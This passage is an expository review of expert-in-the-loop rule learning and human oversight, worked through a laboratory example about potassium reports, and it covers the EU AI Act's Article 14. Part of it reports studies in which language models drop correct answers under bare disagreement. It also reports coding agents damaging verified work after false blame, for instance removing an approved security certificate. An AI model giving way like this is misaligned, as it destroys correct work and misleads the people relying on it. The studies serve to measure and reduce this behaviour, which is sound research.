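A drawback of this caution is that the result can depend on when the session ends. Suppose the biochemist refutes three explanations in a row, each with a valid counterexample, and then her shift ends. The session does not count as intelligible for her, although her counterexamples are better evidence of understanding than a RATIFY, which she could have sent without reading anything. If she stays for a fourth explanation and accepts it, the whole session counts as intelligible for her, including the three explanations she refuted.

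A machine that is right to keep its explanation when the expert disagrees gets the same poor score. The clinic's samples, which leak potassium during hours in a courier's van, provide an example. Suppose the machine and the biochemist both decide against a call about a report on one of these samples, she because the reading is only slightly high and the machine because the sample came from the clinic. She refutes the machine's reason because she thinks location is irrelevant, and the machine refutes hers. If neither changes position, the session is intelligible for neither of them, although the machine has found a real problem with the clinic's samples. PXP allows the machine to refute the expert, but the machine would have scored better here by dropping the clue about location, which would have made the session two-way intelligible.

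Counting the expert's counterexamples would help show whether she understood the machine's rule. If a counterexample fits the rule she is objecting to but has a different right answer from the one the rule gives, she has probably understood the rule. It is harder to judge whether the machine understood her, because a language model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation it received.

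### Giving way without a reason

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how often language models change their answers when another assistant disagrees. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. After answering, the model was told that another assistant, either anonymous or specialised in the subject, had given the opposite answer. The other assistant never gave a reason, so the model had no explanation to understand.

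GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was a specialist. Disagreement from the specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

Changing an answer is sometimes right, of course, so Tang and Lin work out when it pays. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the rate at which the model changes correct answers, and *b* the rate at which it changes wrong ones. With yes-or-no questions, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so

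`change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h`

This is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Suppose a model first gets 90 of 100 questions right, then changes 10% of its correct answers and so loses nine. To break even, it has to fix nine of its ten wrong answers, which is nine times the rate at which it changes correct ones. If it fixes wrong answers at only twice that rate, it gains two and loses nine, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 83%.

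All the models were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones, but seldom by enough to break even. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions, with somewhat different prompts. Only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the break-even point. Its accuracy did not fall, while the other three became less accurate. The problem therefore also affects newer models, though it isn't inevitable.

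PXP messages include an explanation, so these bare disagreements are not quite PXP exchanges. Tang and Lin came closer by giving the specialist a short argument for the opposite answer. This raised the rate of changed answers by 12.7 to 35.6 points in five models. Llama-3.3-70B changed 43.4% of its answers and lost 28.4 points of accuracy. The prompts also differed in how much filler text they contained, so the argument may not account for the whole increase.

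In the cleanest comparison, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave exactly the same argument, without filler. Three models went against their original answer 4.4 to 5.6 points more often when the argument came from the specialist. The extra changes can't come from a better grasp of the argument, because the argument was the same, though it can be sensible to trust a specialist more.

One side can also give way after assessing the evidence correctly. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested language models working as agents on computer tasks. Each agent had correct, finished work when a message or file falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agent could find evidence that supported the work, but not the outside facts needed to establish whether the work was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

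Fourteen recent models running in the coding tool Claude Code damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs, depending on the model. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that the site needed a certificate for secure connections and that there was no replacement, then removed the approved one anyway. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in 19.66% of its runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence that supported the work.

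If a PXP session records a reversal like this as REVISE, the score counts it in the machine's favour. A log would be more useful if it also recorded whether the machine's first answer was right. Researchers could then use Tang and Lin's formula to see whether the revisions helped overall. They could also give the machine a new case to which the expert's reason applies. If it has learned from the biochemist's objection to report C, it should decide against a call about another damaged sample without being told, unless something else about the patient suggests danger.

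Another option is to require evidence before the machine accepts a correction. Mao and colleagues tested a rule that forbade agents to undo verified work without presenting new, independently checkable evidence. Over two models and four agent programs, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.89% to 13.15%. In PXP, a similar rule could require a counterexample before any REVISE. However, every accusation in these tests was false, so the results don't show how often the rule would make an agent resist a justified correction. Requiring a counterexample would also block a correction from a biochemist who knew about burst cells only from her training.

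## When experts miss faults or give wrong corrections

Whether a machine should defer to an expert depends on how often the expert is right. An expert can accept a faulty rule or reject a sound one. Researchers have mostly studied missed faults, and nearly all their participants were lay people. Wrong corrections have received less attention, but simple arithmetic shows that a few can do lasting damage if the learner treats each one as final.

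### How often lay people find the fault

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked a language model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, said whether each was correct and, if not, named the wrong step. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, such as a missing step or a wrong operator.

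| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps, with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did better than plain text on both accuracy measures, but pairwise comparisons showed no significant differences in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for judgement, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake, so the exact significance levels are uncertain.

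The first column of scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Finding the wrong step is harder to do by guessing, since each solution had four to seven steps, and on that measure students with the diagram scored 19 points higher than those with plain text. Students with plain text still failed to find about a third of the errors in problems meant for children. Faults in a working system are usually much rarer than the nine in ten here, and people who rarely see one may well check less carefully.

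To construct a counterexample, a person has to predict what the system will do with a new case. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate an explanation must be for people to make such predictions. Their 200 online participants, all with degrees, saw curves that a simulated AI had classified as A if one short stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but in three of the four groups the researchers had shifted the highlighting partly off target. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

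| Heatmap on target | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two lower groups learned almost nothing. Nobody in them scored above 75%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Explanations of neural networks are often not fully faithful, so a heatmap that is 70% right is realistic.

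A perfect heatmap did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who had one, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, but 11 of those 23 couldn't state the rule. Such a person might notice an odd answer but object to the wrong reason. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Asking an expert whether an explanation makes sense to her is therefore a weak test of whether she could find a fault in it.

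Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A biochemist reading a rule about potassium has such knowledge, which could help her notice an implausible condition or lead her to see what she expects.

### Order effects and trust

Earlier research had suggested that people who see a system succeed at first later rely on it too much. If so, the order of the cases could make people's corrections less accurate. Pesenti and colleagues tested this by showing people blurred photographs in which a classifier had supposedly drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

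In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 images in one session. The classifier was right on 60% of the images for everyone, but its errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and heard that the model had been learning from feedback between the sessions. It was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of images in the first session, depending on the group, and on 60% in the second session for everyone.

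The order in which participants met the classifier's errors made little difference. In the first experiment, their final boxes covered 75–76% of the face on average in all three groups, and in the second session of the other experiment they covered 78% in all three. The clearest effect within a session was on hard images where the classifier's box was wrong. There, the final boxes of people who had met most of the errors early overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The order of the two sessions had no effect on agreement with the classifier.

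Image difficulty affected people's accuracy far more than image order did. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in hard ones. A designer would therefore gain more from a second opinion on hard cases than from shuffling the order.

Giving feedback may also change how much people trust the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 online workers review 90 images from a simulated face detector that made 18 errors. Some workers redrew the detector's boxes, believing it would learn from this, while others only marked each result right or wrong. Those who redrew boxes trusted the detector less than the others did and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

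Those two groups differed in what they did and in what they believed about updates. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two factors with 107 participants, some carried over from the earlier study. What participants believed about updates made no difference. People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the detector had got worse, but their trust ratings and accuracy estimates didn't differ significantly from those of people who didn't redraw boxes. The abstract says that feedback lowered trust, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the 2020 study.

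Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Correcting the words the program relied on had no effect on participants' trust in it or their estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people resent fixing obvious errors but not adjusting matters of opinion, such as which words are most relevant. They may be right, but the image and text tasks also differed in other ways.

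Participants in every group of the text experiments, including those who gave no feedback, thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. This false impression may be a bigger problem for a refutation loop than lost trust, because a biochemist who thinks the rules are getting better has less reason to keep looking for faults.

### Correct rules that people cannot use

People can do worse after reading a rule, even when the rule is correct. To test this, Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that participants could not rely on experience. They compared 29 online workers who studied only examples with 29 who also saw explanations of machine-learned rules. All 58 had scored near the average on a pre-test.

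The rule for winning in two moves was short. The player should make a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is free. People who read this rule did better than those who taught themselves. The rule for winning in three moves contained the two-move rule and several further conditions, and people who read it got worse. The rule for winning in one move made no difference, probably because applying it is no easier than looking for the winning move.

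The researchers attribute the harm to the number of possible rules a reader would have to search through, which for this game is 32ⁿ, where *n* is the number of clauses. They estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that online workers could handle two clauses, or 1,024 possible rules, and students four, or about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion possible rules. The estimates come from the same experiment as the harm they explain, so they need an independent test. The student group was also too small to show an effect, with two people learning alone and seven with explanations.

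This experiment measured how well people played, not whether they could find a mistake in a rule. But a reader who can't keep a rule in mind probably can't check it either.

Those explanations came from hand-made templates. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote the explanations instead. The learned strategy was to find a broken part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the remaining suspect parts in half. The analysis covered 144 online participants, of whom 40 learned alone, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by human experts. The three groups' performance did not differ significantly on the circuit task or on two related tasks.

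Among the 56 people who did well on their first trial, those who read the experts' text did better on circuits than the other two groups. The researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards, so a new study would need to confirm it. Language models acting as judges had preferred the explanations written by language models to hand-made templates from earlier studies, so the judges' ratings are a poor guide to what helps people.

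### What is known about domain experts

There is much less evidence on domain experts. In one study, two radiologists assessed a system's explanations of chest X-rays, and in another, nine software specialists reviewed a language model's claims. Neither study included deliberately planted errors, so the number of faults these experts missed is unknown. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which domain experts were more likely than novices to check a system's output before relying on it, but this does not give a detection rate.

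Experts still make ordinary errors of judgement. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) examines 20 biases that could distort how people interpret learned rules. Rules usually come with figures for how often they hold and how many cases they cover, and psychologists have long known that people combine such figures badly. The review found little research on this problem in machine learning.

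### What a wrong constraint does

Suppose the biochemist adds 20 hard constraints over a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of excluding the true rule. The true rule survives all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. By the fourteenth constraint, it has more likely than not been excluded. An expert who is right 95% of the time will therefore usually leave the learner unable to find the true rule.

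Treating the expert's mistakes as independent is a strong assumption. If all 20 constraints came from one belief with a 5% chance of being wrong, the true rule would survive 95% of the time. In practice, only some of her mistakes will share a cause, so the real figure probably lies between 95% and the figure for independent mistakes.

A wrong label usually does less harm than a wrong hard constraint. If the learner tolerates some noise, correct labels can outweigh the wrong one, but no amount of data can overturn a hard constraint. A wrong constraint may also go unnoticed, because the best rule it allows may still fit the data tolerably well.

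Asking again, or asking more people, lowers the error rate per constraint:

| Who checks each constraint | Chance that it wrongly excludes the true rule | Chance that the rule survives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 5% | 36% |
| One expert, whose second look catches half her errors | 2.5% | 60% |
| A majority of three independent experts | 0.7% | 86% |

The last row is optimistic because three biochemists who learned from the same textbook may share its mistakes, in which case three votes are little more reliable than one. Getting three votes also takes three times as many hours.

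### Asking the expert again

Asking the expert to check every correction twice would be tedious, so a program needs some way to choose. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes skeptical learning, in which the program questions a label only if its own prediction looks reliable and the label does not. *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022) gives a simple measure of suspicion:

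`suspicion = probability of the model's best answer − probability of the user's answer`

If the model gives "call" a probability of 0.9 and the biochemist enters "no call", the suspicion is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the program prompts her to check. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the suspicion is only 0.1, and the program accepts her answer.

This measure can give high suspicion scores to the corrections needed to fix a model. A model that has learned "call if potassium is high" will give "call" a high probability for report C, the damaged sample, so her correction will look suspicious. The program is more likely to question a correction when the model is more confident in its mistake.

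False alarms can also outnumber real ones. If 5 of her 100 corrections are wrong, and the program questions 80% of wrong corrections and 10% of right ones, it will question four wrong corrections and nine or ten right ones. About 70% of its queries will then be false alarms. According to the 2020 paper, an overconfident model may keep challenging a user regardless of her record, until it overloads and alienates her.

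Asking the expert again works best against slips. *Help the machine to help you* (2025), which concerns programs that predict a person's location from sensor readings, lists inattention and misunderstanding the question among the reasons for wrong labels. Asking again may fix both. But if the biochemist sincerely believes that location never matters, she will give the same answer twice. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) points out that, in standard skeptical learning, a wrong label that passes the check stays in the data for good. The program would have to recheck old examples as well as new ones to find it.

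### Constraints that can yield or be withdrawn

A soft constraint lowers a rule's score instead of excluding the rule, so enough evidence can outweigh it. For example, the biochemist's ban on using location hid the fact that clinic samples leak potassium in the courier's van. If 5% of her bans are wrong, the odds are 19 to 1 that this one is right. Suppose the best rule that uses location and the best rule that doesn't would each fit 90% of reports if true. Each report that only the location rule gets right then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After two such reports, the odds are 81 to 19, or about 4 to 1, that the ban is wrong.

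Two reports are too few in practice, because a learner may compare thousands of rules, and some banned rule will fit a couple of extra reports by chance. The learner should require more evidence or test the banned rule on reports that weren't used to choose it. The weight also depends on a reliable estimate of how often the expert is wrong, which few laboratories have.

Another protection is to keep every constraint removable and to record who added it, when, and because of which case. If each of 20 constraints has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 38% chance that exactly one is wrong and a 26% chance that two or more are. If one is wrong, the learner can drop each in turn and search again, which takes 20 searches. If two are wrong, it has 190 pairs to try. A good record shortens this work because related constraints can be found and removed together. Once somebody learns about the courier's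 van, for example, the laboratory can look up and withdraw every constraint based on the belief that location is irrelevant.

### What a rational revision keeps and gives up

Once a constraint can yield, something has to determine which item gives way in a conflict. Belief-change theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson founded in 1985, studies this question in general. Its central idea is to accept new information while changing as little as possible. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, apply it to people who correct a classifier's rules. They examine five requirements, which logicians call postulates:

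| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | the revised knowledge includes the feedback |
| Inclusion | it contains nothing except old knowledge and the feedback |
| Consistency | it never gives one case incompatible answers |
| Relevance | it loses an old item only if that item contributes to a conflict |
| Uniformity | two pieces of feedback that conflict with exactly the same old items cause the same losses |

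The success postulate assumes that new information is always correct. Rago and Martinez argue that this suits a developer who is debugging a model, but not a product with thousands of users. In their account, feedback takes priority over existing knowledge during development, neither takes priority during evaluation by a group of users, and existing knowledge takes priority after deployment.

Suppose the laboratory has stored the rule "call if potassium is high" and two past reports. Report B had normal potassium and needed no call. Report E came from a ward patient with kidney failure, a damaged sample and a reading of 7.4, and did need one. After seeing report C, the biochemist enters "if the sample is damaged, do not call". This conflicts with the stored rule, because some damaged samples have high readings, and also with report E. Each setting could resolve the conflict differently:

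| Setting | Her feedback becomes | The old rule becomes | Report E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | no call if damaged | call if high and undamaged | changes to "no call" |
| Evaluation | no call if damaged, unless there is kidney failure | call if high and either undamaged or with kidney failure | stays "call" |
| Deployment | no call if damaged and not high | call if high | stays "call" |

Report B is kept in every row because it conflicts with nothing, as the relevance requirement demands. The development setting meets the success requirement but overwrites E, a correct record, so the next patient like E gets no call. The deployment setting keeps E but accepts so little of the feedback that report C would still trigger a call, which is the mistake the expert objected to.

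Strict inclusion forbids the revision in every row, because each revision rewrites the old rule, her feedback or both. For example, "call if high and undamaged" is neither an old rule nor her feedback. In the development setting, the laboratory would instead have to delete "call if potassium is high", and would then have no rule for calling about report A. After deployment, it would have to reject her feedback outright. Rago and Martinez therefore propose looser versions that let a revision narrow the old rules, the feedback or both, depending on the setting.

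The evaluation setting gives the best result here, but the postulates alone don't lead to it. Report E came from a ward, so "no call if damaged, unless the patient is on a ward" would also remove the conflict. Someone who knows about kidneys has to choose between the two. Accepting only part of a correction can also be unfair. The paper's example is a rule meant for a whole population that the system ends up applying only to an ethnic minority.

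The proposal is theoretical and has not yet been tested experimentally. It also treats each piece of feedback separately and leaves long sequences of corrections to future work, so it doesn't yet show how to manage 20 constraints that arrive over a year. It is useful because a laboratory could state in advance what its system will do with an objection, then check that the system does so.

### When the machine is right

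A machine can improve on what experts have told it if it has another source of evidence. The best-known example is Adam, a robot scientist that went into service at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains that Adam worked on yeast metabolism, starting from a logical model built by people. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* describes such a model, a set of logical facts linking genes to enzymes and enzymes to chemical reactions.

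Biologists' model of yeast had gaps. They knew that yeast had certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam compared gene sequences in databases to find likely candidates, then tested them by growing yeast. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes how Adam chose experiments to keep the total cost low, controlled the laboratory equipment, recorded the results and updated the model. People only maintained the machines and refilled supplies. Adam's builders report that it discovered new knowledge this way.

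Adam filled gaps that biologists already knew about and did not overturn anything they believed. It is therefore good evidence that a machine can add to an expert's model, but not that a machine can refute an expert's belief. It does show what refutation would require, above all a way to test a claim without asking the person who made it.

In the dispute about location, a fresh blood sample could provide that test. The learner first has to search without the ban, as a trial, to discover that a rule using location fits better. It then has to pick a patient for whom the two rules predict different results. A fresh sample from a ward patient would be useless, because both rules predict the same result. A clinic patient with a high reading and an undamaged sample would be useful, because the biochemist's rule predicts that a fresh sample will also read high and the learner's rule predicts that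 it will read normal. If fresh samples normally confirm 90% of such readings, the chance that fresh samples from four such patients would all read normal is one in 10,000.

The learner also has to present its evidence in a form that she can check. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* notes that a robot scientist can record every step of an investigation as a by-product of its work, which human scientists rarely do. With such a record, the learner could show her the readings from the clinic, the results of the fresh samples and the constraint they contradict. Simply overriding her could make her trust the learner less. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which people lost trust in a decision-maker who asked for their views and then ignored them.

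The PXP protocol does not specify who decides if the machine refutes the expert and she does not change her mind. In the laboratory, the fresh samples could resolve the disagreement. If they read high, she was right and the ban on location should stay, but if they read normal, she should withdraw it.

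## Whether the loop gives meaningful human oversight

Oversight means supervising a system and having the authority to change what it does. A refutation loop can provide this only under certain conditions. An expert who can correct a learner doesn't necessarily control the system that a hospital runs. The hospital may have installed an older version of the rules, or the supplier may later retrain the model without her corrections.

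### Five requirements

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
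- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two related tests. The system's behaviour should respond to a person's reasons (tracking), and it should be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it (tracing).

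Applying these criteria to a refutation loop gives five more specific requirements. The list draws on both works, but neither presents it in this form.

| Requirement | Criterion | How it could fail in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The expert sees what the deployed system acts on | epistemic access | she reads a rule, but a neural network makes the decisions |
| She is able to judge it | epistemic access | the rule has too many conditions to keep in mind |
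| She has time to judge it | self-control | forty rule changes arrive in one morning |
| She may reject it | causal power | only the supplier can edit the rules |
| Her rejection binds the deployed system and survives retraining | causal power, tracking | the next version drops her exception |

Intentions matter throughout. A biochemist whose manager wants fewer telephone calls may approve a rule that she would otherwise question.

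### How the systems compare

The next table covers three of the requirements. It leaves out the expert's ability to reject something, because all the systems in it allow that, and her time, because few of the studies measured it.

| System | Sees what acts? | Able to judge it? | Does a rejection bind and last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | yes, if the hospital runs the displayed rules | yes, with some knowledge of logic | yes, while someone keeps the constraints |
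| PEIRS | yes | yes, one case at a time | yes, the exception stays in the tree |
| RuleChef | yes | yes, but side effects are hard to foresee | not always, since a later patch can undo it |
| Network with a penalty on its explanations | no, only a heatmap | partly | uncertain, since the heatmap may change more than the behaviour |

The rule-based systems do better, mainly because the text that the expert reads is also the program that runs. This advantage disappears if the rules only describe another model. In Rago and Martinez's scheme, feedback changes a logical description of a classifier but not the classifier itself. Suppose the biochemist adds "no call if the sample is damaged" to such a description, and the network behind it still calls about 40 of 100 damaged samples. The rule then agrees with the network on only about 60% of the cases it covers. Rago and Martinez suggest that this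 kind of measure could show when to retrain the classifier. Until someone retrains it, the biochemist has a pseudo-option, because the new rule doesn't change the network's calls.

Retraining raises the same problem. A network that learned to ignore the ward may start using it again if the next training run omits the expert's masks. Rerunning her corrected cases on each new version would help reveal this.

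### Reviewing rules instead of decisions

Reviewing a rule takes far less work than reviewing each decision it makes. The commercial successor to PEIRS was interpreting about 8,000 reports a day. If a person needed one minute to check each report, checking them all would take 133 hours a day, or about 17 people working eight-hour shifts. If the laboratory changed ten rules a day and each took 15 minutes to review, one person could do it in two and a half hours. (The times are invented, but the gap would remain large with any plausible ones.)

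A person who reviews a model's rules can refute one before it affects anybody, whereas a technician who supervises individual calls has to catch each mistake as it occurs.

The reviewer reads the whole rule but sees only some of the cases it will apply to, which limits her oversight. Ruling out a rare error by random testing takes thousands of cases. A mistaken refutation also affects as many decisions as a correct one.

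### Automation bias

Even an expert with enough information and authority may approve whatever the machine proposes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a technician telephones about report C because the screen shows "call". In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

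The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many refutation loops also make correcting take more effort than accepting. In Aleph, the expert can accept a rule by typing `ok`, but a useful objection requires finding a case and typing it in the right form.

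Training may help people reject incorrect advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The rate of following incorrect advice was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public, but the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. The two groups also differ in more than their training, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap. The experiment measured only errors of commission, and errors of omission may matter more to someone reviewing a rule set, where the fault is often a missing rule.

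People who rely on a system for a long time could become worse at overseeing it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that pathologists who work with diagnostic AI may gradually lose the skill they need to check it, and that hospitals must therefore keep that skill in practice. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

More encouragingly, Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators did catch automated systems' errors, though they judge the evidence on oversight to be mixed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the task alone. A short rule about potassium may meet that condition, while a heatmap of an X-ray may not. People also rely less on a machine when they have to decide before seeing its advice. Before looking at the learner's rule,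 the biochemist could write down when damaged samples need a call.

Another option is for the system to ask for human judgement only when its prediction is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For a doubtful sample, the laboratory's system might exclude "file the report" and leave the biochemist to choose between "telephone now" and "request a fresh sample". In some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the set. But nobody checks a wrong answer if it is the only one in the set.

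### Critiques of oversight mandates

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents that deal with this oversight, and argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, Green argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Green later added in the *Financial Times* that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review (Ford School, 2025).

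The critique still applies to current policy. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework to state legislation.

A refutation loop could create the same problem with responsibility. Suppose the hospital makes the biochemist responsible for the potassium rules, but the supplier decides which concepts the rules may use and when to release a new version. If a patient is harmed because the rules can't mention damaged samples, she will have approved the rules but had no way to prevent the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar example of a manager who is officially responsible for a system but doesn't understand it and can't change it, and concludes that this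 arrangement fails the tracing test. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the biochemist wouldn't be morally responsible either, because responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

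This proposal allows refutation loops but requires evidence that they work. A laboratory could plant known faults in a rule set and count how many the biochemist finds in an ordinary working day. Lay people missed many planted faults, so a laboratory shouldn't assume a high detection rate.

### Who is in control

Natarajan and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems described as human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop. In a human-in-the-loop system, they say, the AI makes the decisions and people guide or correct it, as when a program recommends videos and takes feedback on unsuitable ones. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decisions and could do so without the AI. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and the AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician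 may change the prescription or reply that the patient's acute pain matters more.

By this definition, a potassium system that automatically phones doctors is human-in-the-loop, even if the biochemist has refuted its rules many times. If the system only advises a technician, who then decides whether to call, it is AI-in-the-loop. The same laboratory could use both. Natarajan and colleagues see the two arrangements as nested, with automation suited to well-defined tasks inside a larger process that people direct.

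The distinction changes what an evaluation should measure. For an automated system, accuracy and similar scores cover much of what matters. For a system that advises people, Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to measure the effect on the person and on the goal of the whole process, such as patients' health. They also consider ablation studies essential for such systems. These studies remove one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

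Here is an invented example of how the two kinds of measurement can disagree, based on 1,000 reports:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the rules | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the technician catches | 80 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 30 |

The new rules are twice as accurate, but the technician trusts them more and checks less, so more errors get through. The new version would score better in an evaluation of the rules alone. A fuller evaluation would also test technicians who have no rules, and technicians who see the rules but not the reasons for them.

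However, the name of an arrangement doesn't show who controls it. A technician who has the final say but approves every suggestion is in charge only formally. To find out whether she is checking the suggestions, the laboratory would have to insert some wrong ones and see whether she rejects them.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include certain regulated products and safety components, which Annex I covers, and systems for sensitive uses such as education and criminal proceedings, which Annex III lists. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

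- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

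As of December 2026, none of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed it. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2028 |

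A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The potassium system would probably fall under the 2028 date if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval.

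In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls some of the causes, including workload, training and accountability. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people under Article 26, but has no matching duty to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will simply add a warning notice, and they argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They also warn that overseers who hear only about over-reliance may start rejecting correct outputs.

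### Correcting a model and supervising it

A refutation loop during development doesn't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article concerns the period of use. Complying with Article 14 doesn't require such a loop either, because the article gives overseers the power to reverse an output but doesn't require the model to learn from the reversal. A technician could cancel the same false call every morning for a year and still have all the powers the article lists. Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to monitor systems after sale, may lead the provider to fix the fault.

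The two activities also reveal different faults. During development, the biochemist can take her time, invent awkward cases and reject a whole rule without putting a patient at risk. But she can't foresee every change. If the hospital's new courier keeps samples in a van for hours, only somebody watching the system in use can notice that the readings have become unreliable.

People may have less authority to change the model just when this kind of evidence appears. Rago and Martinez's scheme, for example, gives existing knowledge priority over feedback after deployment. This protects a widely used product from mistaken feedback but could also delay a correction that patients need. A laboratory could manage both risks by letting the technician override a single output immediately, while requiring the biochemist's review before any change to the rules.

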